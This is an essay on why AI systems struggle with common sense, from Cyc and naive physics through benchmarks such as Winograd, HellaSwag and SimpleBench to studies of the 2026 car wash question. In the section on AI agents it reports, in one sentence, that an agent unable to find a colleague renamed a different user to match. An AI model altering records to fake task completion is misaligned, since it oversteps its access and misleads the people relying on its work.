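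General rules greatly reduce the number of facts people have to type in. The 10,000 most common kinds of living thing make about 50 million pairs, and Cyc needs facts about these pairs, such as that no moose is a mouse and no mouse is an oak. Instead of entering each fact separately, the staff gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

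Every assertion in Cyc belongs to one or more contexts, which its developers call microtheories. The statement that you cannot see anything holds in the context of total darkness, so it does not contradict the statement about noses, which belongs to a context that assumes enough light. Likewise, Cyc's Star Wars microtheory can list several Jedi without contradicting the assertion that there are none in the real world.

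Nearly all the assertions are defaults. The developers at first gave each one a numerical certainty, but dozens of people were making up numbers like 0.99982, and they gave this up. Cyc now collects arguments for and against an answer and prefers the more specific ones. Suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard from Vitoria, Cyc concludes that he speaks Basque. (This preference is no help with Richard Nixon, since "Quaker" is no more specific than "Republican".)

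Lenat and Marcus work through one inference in detail. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling. Cyc assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. In outline, the argument runs:

```
Given:   p sees p's daughter d take her first step
Assume:  p is not smiling

1. d is p's child         A daughter is one of a person's children
2. p loves d              People love their children
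3. p knows d has walked   People who see an event know who did what
4. d has achieved         A first step is a significant
   something                accomplishment
5. p is happy             People are happy to find out that someone
                            they love has accomplished something
6. p is smiling           People smile when something makes them happy

Line 6 contradicts the assumption, so p is smiling.
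```

The logic is valid, but several of the rules have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument and not a proof. Longer arguments are more likely to run into an exception. If each step in a hundred-step argument held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold only about 37% of the time.

Speed was another problem. Cyc has a general theorem prover that can in principle attempt any question, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, and the staff turned it off around 2013. By then Cyc relied on special-purpose reasoners, of which it had more than 1,100 by 2023. One stores answers to questions about location in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. In practice, Cyc used the general logic to write facts down and a very large collection of shortcuts to reason with them.

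### Did Cyc fail?

By 1995, a person-century of work had given Cyc about a million handwritten axioms. In the mid-1990s interview *CYC-O*, WIRED asked Lenat why his estimate of the rules needed had risen from one million to two million and then four million. He replied that his team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and that another 20 to 40 million items had to go in over the next decade. Liu's *Cyc* puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is about $7 and eight minutes of work per rule, which seems low, but nobody knew how many rules would be enough.

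Cyc did find customers. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic asked for its help to prevent terrorism, detect insider trading and streamline databases. In a project with the clinic, Cyc started from statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. Most of these links were noise, so Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. A chain leading to early osteoporosis, for example, might also imply slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in patient records. The work is useful, but it draws mostly on expert knowledge of biology rather than everyday facts.

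AI researchers were less impressed with Cyc than its customers were. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) reports that most of them considered it "a very elaborate failure", including many who worked on representing knowledge. Few outsiders used it, and people who needed a source of everyday facts used almost anything else, such as Wikipedia. Its developers had published surprisingly few examples of its reasoning, and they seemed to have dropped their goal of encoding 400 articles without saying so. Outside researchers who tried a version of Cyc found more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them almost empty, in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep.

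Davis did not think this settled the matter. Almost everything in Cyc is presumably true, so checking its statements reveals little. How much everyday knowledge it covers matters more, but nobody has a full list to compare it with. Cyc is also proprietary, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this as a possible reason for Cyc's lukewarm reception.

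Cyc missed one goal that outsiders can judge. In 1995 Lenat wrote that his hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years were "very high", because he believed Cyc was about to make them possible. In 2023 he and Marcus reported that people still checked every axiom by hand before entering it. Meanwhile, language models had learned to handle ordinary text without a handwritten base of facts, so the chicken-and-egg problem was easier to escape than Lenat had thought.

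Lenat defended the approach until his death in 2023. He and Marcus argue that Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and where each fact came from, which matters in fields such as medicine. They also argue that text leaves out the most obvious facts. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe returns millions of pages, none of which answers the question, because nobody needs to ask it. ChatGPT got a similar question wrong in 2023. It also wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Lenat and Marcus propose using Cyc to generate millions or billions of obvious statements for training language models, and to check the models' output.

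The record of reasons is an advantage. The argument that text leaves out everyday facts is weaker, because a fact that nobody states can still affect what people write. For example, stories in which cats drown or suffocate are evidence that cats breathe. Lenat and Marcus propose their combined system but describe no experiment in which Cyc made a language model more reliable.

### Hayes and everyday physics

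Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author on the situation calculus, instead proposed to formalise what ordinary people know about the physical world in his 1978 "Naive Physics Manifesto". He wanted a large theory, because everyday concepts come in closely connected clusters and a few axioms about one concept would not capture much. He meant it to describe what people expect, even where they are wrong. Most people are surprised by their first siphon, so a faithful theory of everyday liquids would imply that siphons don't work.

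Later researchers mostly chose smaller "microworlds", each covering a few kinds of event. Even these take a lot of work. *Pouring Liquids* (Davis, 2010) develops a whole theory of liquids and slowly moving solid objects to prove that someone can pour a liquid from one container into another. Marcus and Davis later published a theory of reasoning about containers from incomplete information. They called it "hardly elegant", but they had not seen anyone else tackle the same problems. Hayes's approach can give a much deeper account of pouring than Cyc's collection of separate facts, but a kitchen involves hundreds of topics like pouring.

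### Facts in ordinary language

Other researchers gave up formal logic and collected short phrases, which people without special training could write.

| Collection | What an entry consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | A logical formula in a context | For any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y |
| ConceptNet | Two concepts and a relation | cake – AtLocation – oven |
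| ATOMIC, and COMET's output | An event, a relation and a phrase | Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches – wanted – to start a fire (produced by COMET) |

ConceptNet drew on contributions from the public. A query for things made of wood returned mostly sensible answers, such as tables, chairs and pencils. But Davis and Marcus found its entries too loose for reliable reasoning. It recorded that a cake can be in the oven and that someone can eat it, but not that these can't happen at the same time. It also recorded that both cakes and cooks are used to satisfy hunger, and Davis and Marcus imagine a well-meaning robot that makes a meal of the cook as a result.

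Programs could also collect facts from the web, but the results were worse. By January 2015, one of these programs, NELL, had gathered 89 million candidate facts but assigned high confidence to only about two million. Its collection included 9,047 amphibians but no poems. Learning from data did not succeed immediately either.

ATOMIC, a collection of everyday rules and facts in plain English, had more than 1.3 million entries by 2022 (Choi, *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*). Choi, whose group worked on it, considered this far too few to cover everyday life. ATOMIC was mainly used to train COMET, a language model that produces new entries on request. Choi gave COMET the sentence about Gary and the matches in response to a challenge from Marcus. ATOMIC has no entry about stacking kindling, but COMET produced ten inferences about why Gary might have dropped the matches. Quanta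 Magazine (2020) reports that not all of them made sense, but the first two were that he wanted to start a fire.

COMET could thus draw sensible inferences about a situation that nobody had entered or written a rule for. But it was less dependable than a good handwritten rule. It also inferred that Gary first needed "to get a lighter", which Choi counts as correct, although a man with matches does not need a lighter. COMET had apparently learned that people who light fires often need one, and did not account for what Gary was holding.

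### Rare cases

Davis and Marcus suggest that common sense is hard partly because there are so many rare situations. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but few texts mention this and few waiters face it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred common situations make up 80% of a waiter's work and a million rare ones share the rest equally. After dealing with the common situations, a programmer would have to deal with 10,000 rare ones to cover another 0.2% of the work. This would explain why projects often make quick progress at first and then slow down.

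Rare situations alone don't explain why Cyc in particular fell short, because they are a problem for both approaches. A situation that programmers overlook is likely to be rare in the training data too. Both approaches can also handle some of these situations by generalising. Cyc's rule about heads covers animals that nobody listed, and COMET handled the kindling example.

Perhaps the more serious problem for Cyc was choosing among its rules. It could contain everything needed to reject the glass, along with millions of irrelevant rules. Davis suspects that avoiding distraction by the wrong rules is harder than having enough rules, which is the relevance problem again. A system that learns from data gets practice at this, because its training rewards it for producing what people would find relevant. It should therefore do well in ordinary situations and in new combinations of familiar things.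 I expect its remaining mistakes to come when one unusual detail, like the matches in Gary's hand, makes the usual response wrong.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. We recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. If he was right, no number of staff could collect everything people know by asking them.

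Much of what Cyc's staff collected was not tacit in this sense. Anyone who is asked can say that a horse has one head, even though nobody normally mentions it. But Lenat and Marcus themselves doubt that English can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Polanyi's argument implies that learning will succeed where handwritten rules fail for this kind of knowledge, as long as the data include examples of the skill. This prediction has held up well. Programs have learned to recognise faces from photographs, and language models write grammatical English although no linguist has written down all the rules of English grammar.

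Hubert Dreyfus took a stronger view, which implies trouble for both approaches. He argued that people understand a chair partly because they have bodies that bend and get tired, and that no set of facts can replace this. COMET is some evidence against him, since it has no body and still connects matches with fires. Much everyday understanding evidently does get into text. But describing how to use a can opener is much easier than using one, and Dreyfus may be right about such physical skills for a system that learns only from text.

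### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years. They feel easy because the brain does the work without our noticing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard because we are not very good at it.

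This explanation fits the pin and carrot examples better than the birdcage example. People may have evolved to understand solid objects, but contracts, restaurants and airports are too recent for that, and programmers found them hard to formalise too. The age of a skill is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, since arithmetic and reading novels are both recent but only arithmetic was easy to program.

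Moravec's account suggests that machines are more likely to acquire perception and movement through learning than through handwritten rules. Evolution improved these skills by trial and error, and a machine might do the same with enough trials, whereas programmers cannot look up what evolution found. But the account also suggests that text is the wrong material to learn them from, because animals could see, grasp and keep their balance long before anyone could write. A system trained on text might therefore learn law before it learned to carry a tray, and would need video, simulation or practice with a real body to learn physical skills.

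## Do AI systems now pass tests of common sense?

AI systems now mostly pass written tests of common sense. By September 2026 the best language models scored about as well as ordinary people even on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions designed to show that models couldn't match people. It is harder to say what passing proves, because a test that works for people may not work for machines. David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson project, makes this point in Communications of the ACM. Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* at a superhuman level, but Ferrucci says it didn't do so by understanding what it read, as human contestants do. People tended to assume that it did.

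### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In their Winograd Schema Challenge, a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The sentences come in pairs that differ by a word or two, like this one, which goes back to the computer scientist Terry Winograd:

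- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

"They" refers to the councilmen when the verb is "feared" and to the demonstrators when it is "advocated". The two sentences have the same structure, so a reader can't tell which group is meant from grammar alone. The reader has to know something about what permits are for, why officials refuse them, and how a city council views people who call for violence.

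The pairing also keeps simple tricks from working. A program that always picks the subject of the sentence, or always the nearest noun, gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Levesque and his co-authors also tried to rule out word association. They rejected sentences such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast". Racecars and speed are more obviously linked than councilmen and fear, and occur together so often that a program could find the answer by counting words.

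Programs did poorly on the test at first. In a 2016 competition, the best one got 58% of the questions right. By 2019, several language models scored above 90%, close to what people score.

They did it with a method that nobody designed for the purpose. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a researcher can replace "they" with each candidate in turn and compare the probabilities. If the model gives "because the councilmen feared violence" a higher probability than "because the demonstrators feared violence", its answer is the councilmen. Models scored well above chance with this method alone, and above 90% when researchers also trained them on thousands of similar sentences.

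Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). Morgenstern had already told Communications of the ACM that they had expected a successful system to need commonsense reasoning, and that "This is not the case." She thinks a very large body of text contains the statistics needed to interpret the pronouns, even where the test's designers had tried to remove every giveaway. She accepts that those statistics reflect "some part of the commonsense knowledge that exists", but thinks real common sense would also connect ideas that are far apart in a text, or that the text never mentions.

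Morgenstern and her colleagues said that a pass would require common sense, and changed their minds when machines passed. The change looks suspicious, but there was separate evidence that she was right about the models of the time. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored nearly 90% on the Winograd questions. When Marcus and Davis tried it on everyday situations that year, they found its misunderstandings of basic reality "common and ludicrous". A model could therefore get a near-human score while obviously lacking common sense, which discredits the test but is little evidence about whether later models have common sense.

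### Harder tests and their faults

The original challenge had only 273 questions. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write about 44,000 more in the same style, then used a program to look for giveaways that people might miss. The program trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the collection, using a language model's numerical summary of each question. If these classifiers usually got a question right, its wording was probably giving the answer away, so the researchers removed the question. On the remaining questions, the best model scored 79.1% and people scored 94%.

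HellaSwag, which Zellers and colleagues also published in 2019, consists of short descriptions of everyday activities, each with four possible endings, one real and three written by a language model. The researchers repeatedly trained another model to spot the machine-written endings and replaced the ones it caught with ones it missed. People still scored above 95%, while the best models scored below 48%.

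Neither gap lasted long. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande and 95.3% on HellaSwag. This is now what usually happens to benchmarks. Stanford HAI observes in its *AI Index Report 2026* that models take months to master tests whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years.

Both filters could remove only the shortcuts that models of 2019 were able to find, and a later model may detect subtler ones. There is direct evidence that something like this happens with HellaSwag. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) replaced the description in each question with meaningless placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum"), and more than 65% of the models' answers stayed the same.

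A model that guessed at random among the four options would repeat its answer only 25% of the time. If a model scores 80% on the real test and keeps 65% of its answers when the description is removed, at least 45% of its answers must be correct without it, even though no one can tell what is likely to happen next without knowing what is happening now. In many questions, the real ending probably just reads more naturally than the three that a 2019 model wrote. Chizhov and colleagues also found typos, ungrammatical sentences and questions with more than one good answer, and concluded that nobody should use HellaSwag in its current form to measure common sense. Still, up to a third of the answers changed, so the models were not ignoring the descriptions altogether.

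Davis (2023), in *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, counted 139 tests, of which 102 use text, 18 images, 12 video and 7 simulated physical environments. He found that many contain flawed questions and that some aspects of common sense have no test. He thought researchers had no reliable way to measure an AI system's common sense. He wanted them to put more work into the quality of individual questions, which is hard to do when buying tens of thousands of them from online workers.

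Flawed questions can also make a model look worse than it is. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for giving the correct answer. The difference between 90% and 95% on one of these tests may therefore mean very little.

Another limitation is the multiple-choice format. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a four-year programme called Machine Common Sense, and some participants met most of its goals on existing benchmarks after about a year. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, credited large language models for this but told Communications of the ACM that the results didn't mean the models had learned common sense. He considered multiple-choice questions less informative than tasks in which a system has to produce its own answer. Everyday problems don't come with a list of options that includes the right one. However, most tests avoid free answers because they are difficult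 to score in large numbers.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is also multiple-choice, but its questions have stayed difficult for AI systems for much longer. The project's own early description, *Simple Bench*, credits the test to Philip, creator of the channel AI Explained, who had previously exposed numerous errors in the popular benchmark MMLU. He kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five attempts at the whole set. The questions cover space, time and social situations, and many are trick questions.

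One of the few published examples is about ice cubes. Beth puts four in a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second, some in the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five a minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The right answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot pan. The options also include 20, the total for four minutes at five a minute, and 11, the number she must have added in the third minute.

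This design explains why a model at the bottom of the SimpleBench leaderboard scored worse than chance. Guessing would give about 17%, but the leaderboard lists GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at 10.7%. The wrong options are designed to catch a model that does the arithmetic but ignores the heat, so such a model does worse than one that picks at random.

The best scores have risen substantially since then. The table combines SimpleBench's own leaderboard with two later reports. Mikhail Doroshenko reported in his newsletter that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives the leaderboard as of 8 September 2026.

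| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | August 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 83.6% |
| **Human baseline, nine people** | | **83.7%** |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 86.5% |
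| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 86.6% |

Tabbit's figures conflict with the introduction on SimpleBench's site, which lists Claude Fable's 81.9% as the top score and ranks people above every model tested. The introduction may be older than the leaderboard that Tabbit copied. But Tabbit marks its figures as unverified because it could not recheck the original, so the September scores are less certain than the others.

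Even if Tabbit's figures are right, they are too imprecise to establish exactly when models overtook people. Tabbit reports that nine participants each answered 25 questions, for a total of 225 answers. With so few, luck alone could easily have moved the human score by five points in either direction. Claude Fable 5 was four questions below the human baseline in June and Claude Fable 5.1 was six above it in September, but both results are compatible with a tie.

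The human baseline also depends on who took the test. All nine people were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and nobody controlled for general reasoning ability. The early description of the test claimed that people could score above 90%, a baseline that no model in the table would have reached. Careful people with plenty of time might well do better than 83.7%, since a person who misses the ice cube question knows that ice melts and has usually just read the question too fast.

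Models also get some help from the standard prompt, which tells them to "always pick the most realistic answer". This is a strong hint not to trust the arithmetic, and a user with an ordinary problem is unlikely to give it. But when the SimpleBench team tried a prompt written specially for the test, scores improved only slightly, so the hint probably does not explain most of the rise.

The leaderboard contains some clues about what did cause it. Skill at mathematics was evidently not enough, since OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model designed for mathematics, science and programming, scored only 22.8%. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without special training in step-by-step reasoning, scored 34.5%. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think at length before answering raised its score by only 1.5 points, to 46.4%. These results suggest that extensive knowledge of the world matters more on these questions than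 long calculation, but companies train their models in too many different ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

Some new models scored lower on SimpleBench than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, three and a half points less than GPT-5, and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The record has still risen steadily because it counts only the best model at each date.

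### Fixing errors or solving the problem?

Marcus and Davis do not believe that common sense will emerge from training on text. Around the end of 2024 they wrote that newer models no longer made GPT-3's mistakes but made others of the same kind. Davis had tested an OpenAI model whose answers suggested that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth. It also confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing, and objects moving apart with objects moving together. They argue that developers can fix any one mistake, but new ones keep turning up "because no robust solution has been found".

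AI agents make similar mistakes. In a simulated company with 175 office tasks, the best agent completed 24%. One agent failed because it wrote plain text into a file called answer.docx, which anyone familiar with office software would expect to be a Word document. Another could not find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it renamed a different user to match. Marcus and Davis think such failures will continue, even with more text and video, until researchers work directly on how to reason about things that persist over time and interact in space.

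Optimists about language models can reply that the steady rise in scores shows the problem is being solved. SimpleBench provides good evidence for this because its questions are private, so companies can't train models on them as they can on embarrassing examples from the internet. If developers had only been fixing individual errors, scores on these questions should have stayed roughly the same, but the best score roughly doubled in two years. Progress also extends beyond written questions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than people to solve unfamiliar games.

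The improvement also came without much research aimed at common sense. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 300 papers by subject. It includes 19 papers from 2025 on mathematical reasoning and only two on commonsense reasoning. The paper covers only a selection of research, and companies don't publish everything they do. But if common sense needs its own research programme, as Marcus and Davis believe, it is surprising that models gained so much of it while researchers mostly worked on other things.

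Even private questions, however, can belong to a familiar type. By 2026 the internet was full of trick questions that had fooled language models, with explanations of the tricks, and a model could learn from these to be suspicious of irrelevant arithmetic. That habit would be useful, but it would not help an agent notice that it had renamed the wrong colleague. Anand and colleagues similarly argue that, in reasoning research generally, better scores may come from prompting or a benchmark's structure rather than from better reasoning.

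The other problem is how people choose the questions. SimpleBench's makers wanted questions that models of the time would find difficult. Such a test makes those models look worse than they were, because it leaves out what they could already do. It may also overstate the ability of later models, whose weak spots could be in different places. Part of the rise from 41.7% to 86.6% may therefore reflect the test going out of date.

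But Marcus and Davis's argument also has a gap, because new examples of mistakes keep turning up for people too. The nine participants got about one SimpleBench question in six wrong, and nobody concludes that they lacked common sense. Mistakes are evidence of a missing ability only if they are more frequent than an adult's, or of a kind that no attentive adult would make. Claude Fable 5.1 still missed about 29 of the 213 questions, which supports Marcus and Davis if any seven-year-old could answer them, but is poor evidence against the model if people miss the same ones. We can't tell which is true from an average score, so it would help if benchmark makers reported how many people and how many models got each question right.

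A better experiment would give models and a few hundred adults open-ended questions about everyday life that the question writers had not tried on any model. Researchers would write a new set for each generation of models and include variants in which changing one detail changes the answer. If models matched the adults on several new sets in a row, and people looking for absurd mistakes rarely found any, it would be hard to argue that a robust solution was still missing. If each generation did well on the old questions but scored below the adults on the new ones by about the same wide margin, that would be evidence against the optimists.

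In 2026, some models advised walking to a nearby car wash, leaving the car at home. A single failure like this, however striking, doesn't decide the matter, but such failures become serious evidence for Marcus and Davis if later models get the car wash right and still make the same kind of mistake about other errands. A further gain of a few points on SimpleBench wouldn't decide it either, because both sides expect one.

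## Why do capable models still miss what goes without saying?

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four AI assistants in the original post recommended walking. McCarthy's earlier plan for getting to the airport relied on the same fact, that walking moves a man but not his car.

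In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that 42 of 53 models said "walk" when the AI company Opper first asked them the question, with no other instructions and a forced choice between "walk" and "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and the older, cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

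The wrong answers mostly mentioned the short distance, the fuel saved and the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home. Some right answers were no better reasoned. On its first try, Perplexity's Sonar said to drive because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the owner should walk.

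Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% said drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better. The human score is surprisingly low, perhaps because many participants pressed a button without reading properly. But if everyone who read the question said drive and the rest chose at random, the score would mean that 57% chose at random. That seems too many, so some people probably made the same mistake as the models. Opper had a commercial interest in finding the models unreliable, because it sells access to AI models and tools for giving them more context, which the article recommends as a remedy. However, it published the data from every run.

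### How distance outweighs the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven models leaned towards each answer. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these give access to the exact probability of each possible next word. The researchers put the question to a model, added the word "Final:", and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

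```
s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)
```

A score above zero means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". A score of +2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable, and a score of +13.8 means it is about a million times as probable.

Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six phrasings of the question. The researchers also asked about filling up at a nearby petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a nearby tyre shop. Across all three errands, the six models were right on 9 of 108 prompts.

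The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same question about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. Walking to the car wash is useless at any distance, so the score there should stay below zero throughout.

Instead, the car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee scores. They were just lower, by a roughly constant amount:

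```
s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee, distance) + shift
```

The shift is a negative number that differs from model to model.

| Model | Car wash score at 100 m | Average shift | Distance at which it first prefers driving to the car wash | Distance at which it first prefers driving for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
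| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | −2.0 | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

The purpose of the trip affected every model's answer, but only as one more consideration weighed against the distance. All seven would correctly answer "drive" if the car wash were five kilometres away, but six of them would do so because of the distance.

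GPT-OSS-120B, the exception, answered "drive" even at 10 metres. Its shift was almost the same as that of Qwen3.5-27B, which answered "walk", but its initial bias towards walking was weaker. For coffee 10 metres away, Qwen3.5-27B scored +6.1 and GPT-OSS-120B only +0.9, so a small shift was enough to take GPT-OSS-120B below zero. But in Opper's ten repeats, where models also had to give their reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" only once.

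This experiment has limits. The shift is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 points at 10 metres, compared with an average of 4.9. The scores measure a model's immediate preference, before it writes out any reasoning, and the leading commercial models may work differently. Adding up considerations can also give the right answer. When the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not do the job, five of six models rejected the shop at every price, because the shift was large enough to outweigh the saving.

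Models seem to find questions like the car wash one especially hard. Li, Zhang and colleagues also gave 14 models 142 everyday questions with an unstated requirement. The models averaged 61.5% when some object had to be at the destination, but 82% to 93% for other kinds of requirement, such as the shop being open or offering the right service.

### What people don't write down

Distance may matter so much partly because of reporting bias. People write about what is unusual and, as Lenat and Marcus complained, leave out what everybody knows. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives examples. Writers seldom mention that grass is green, and news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. A system that learned only from how often things appear in text would get a distorted picture of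 the world.

The car wash question fits this pattern. Many people have written that they walked somewhere because it was close, but hardly anyone explains that they took their car to the car wash so that the car would be there. This is a guess about the training data, which none of the car wash studies examined.

Researchers have tested for reporting bias by asking models about the typical colours of objects. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) concluded that this bias inherently limits models that learn only from text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran similar tests on much larger models, including GPT-3, and found that these models could overcome some of the bias. Reporting bias also affects people. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect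 the inadequate information in what sighted people say about those colours.

There is good evidence that at least some of the models know a car has to be at the car wash, so reporting bias probably does not fully explain the car wash failure.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). Without special instructions, the model recommended walking to the car wash in all 20 trials. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The question was leading, but the model could hardly have answered it without knowing that the car had to be there.

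Jo also tried placing different instructions before the question, and tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026).

| Model | Text placed before the question | Share of answers that said drive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are an expert advisor" | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same role, plus facts about the user, who is at home with a Honda Civic in the driveway | 30% |
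| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same role, plus an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All of the above, plus background about the trip | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The role and the four-part instruction | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The four-part instruction inside a 60-line prompt, with two different user profiles | 0% and 30% |

The four-part instruction contains no information about cars, yet it helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more than stating the car's location did. Jo attributes this to the "task" step. In all 17 correct answers, the model described a task involving the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, it described a task for the person. A language model's next words depend on what it has already written, so once it has written that the car must get to the car wash, it is likely to recommend driving.

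The 60-line prompt came from Jo's own product, which coaches people during job interviews. The prompt told the model to "lead with specifics", and Jo thinks this made the model answer before reasoning. In a separate trial, the response opened with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by removing only that line. In the condition that scored 0%, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there, even after giving the answer. The long prompt may therefore have kept the fact from coming up at all.

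In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe a wider problem they call salience bias, in which prominent but irrelevant details lead a model to overlook a basic requirement. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include numbers that invite a calculation. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, and filling an electric car with petrol. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and did not go along with the request. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time. Models failed more often when requests contained more numbers.

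Sometimes a model noticed the problem and carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the requests. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. But they tested only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, and so had shown that it had the knowledge. The result is weak evidence about requests on which a model never mentioned the problem. Those made up 31% of all requests for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 60% for the models that most often failed to mention it.

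Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the internal activity of two open-weight models whether an unstated requirement applied to a question. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied internal activity from a version of the question that stated the requirement into the version that left it unstated. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 600 in Qwen3-14B, but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

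The probe results are weaker evidence than they look, because a probe can tell a trip to wash a car from a trip to buy a gift card at the car wash just by detecting the difference in wording. Li, Krishnan and Padman took their questions from an earlier benchmark, and an audit in *The Model Says Walk* found that only 4 of 100 pairs in that benchmark differed as little as they should. For Qwen3-14B, the copying experiment is better evidence, because copying changed the answer when the requirement applied and had little effect when the requirement did not apply.

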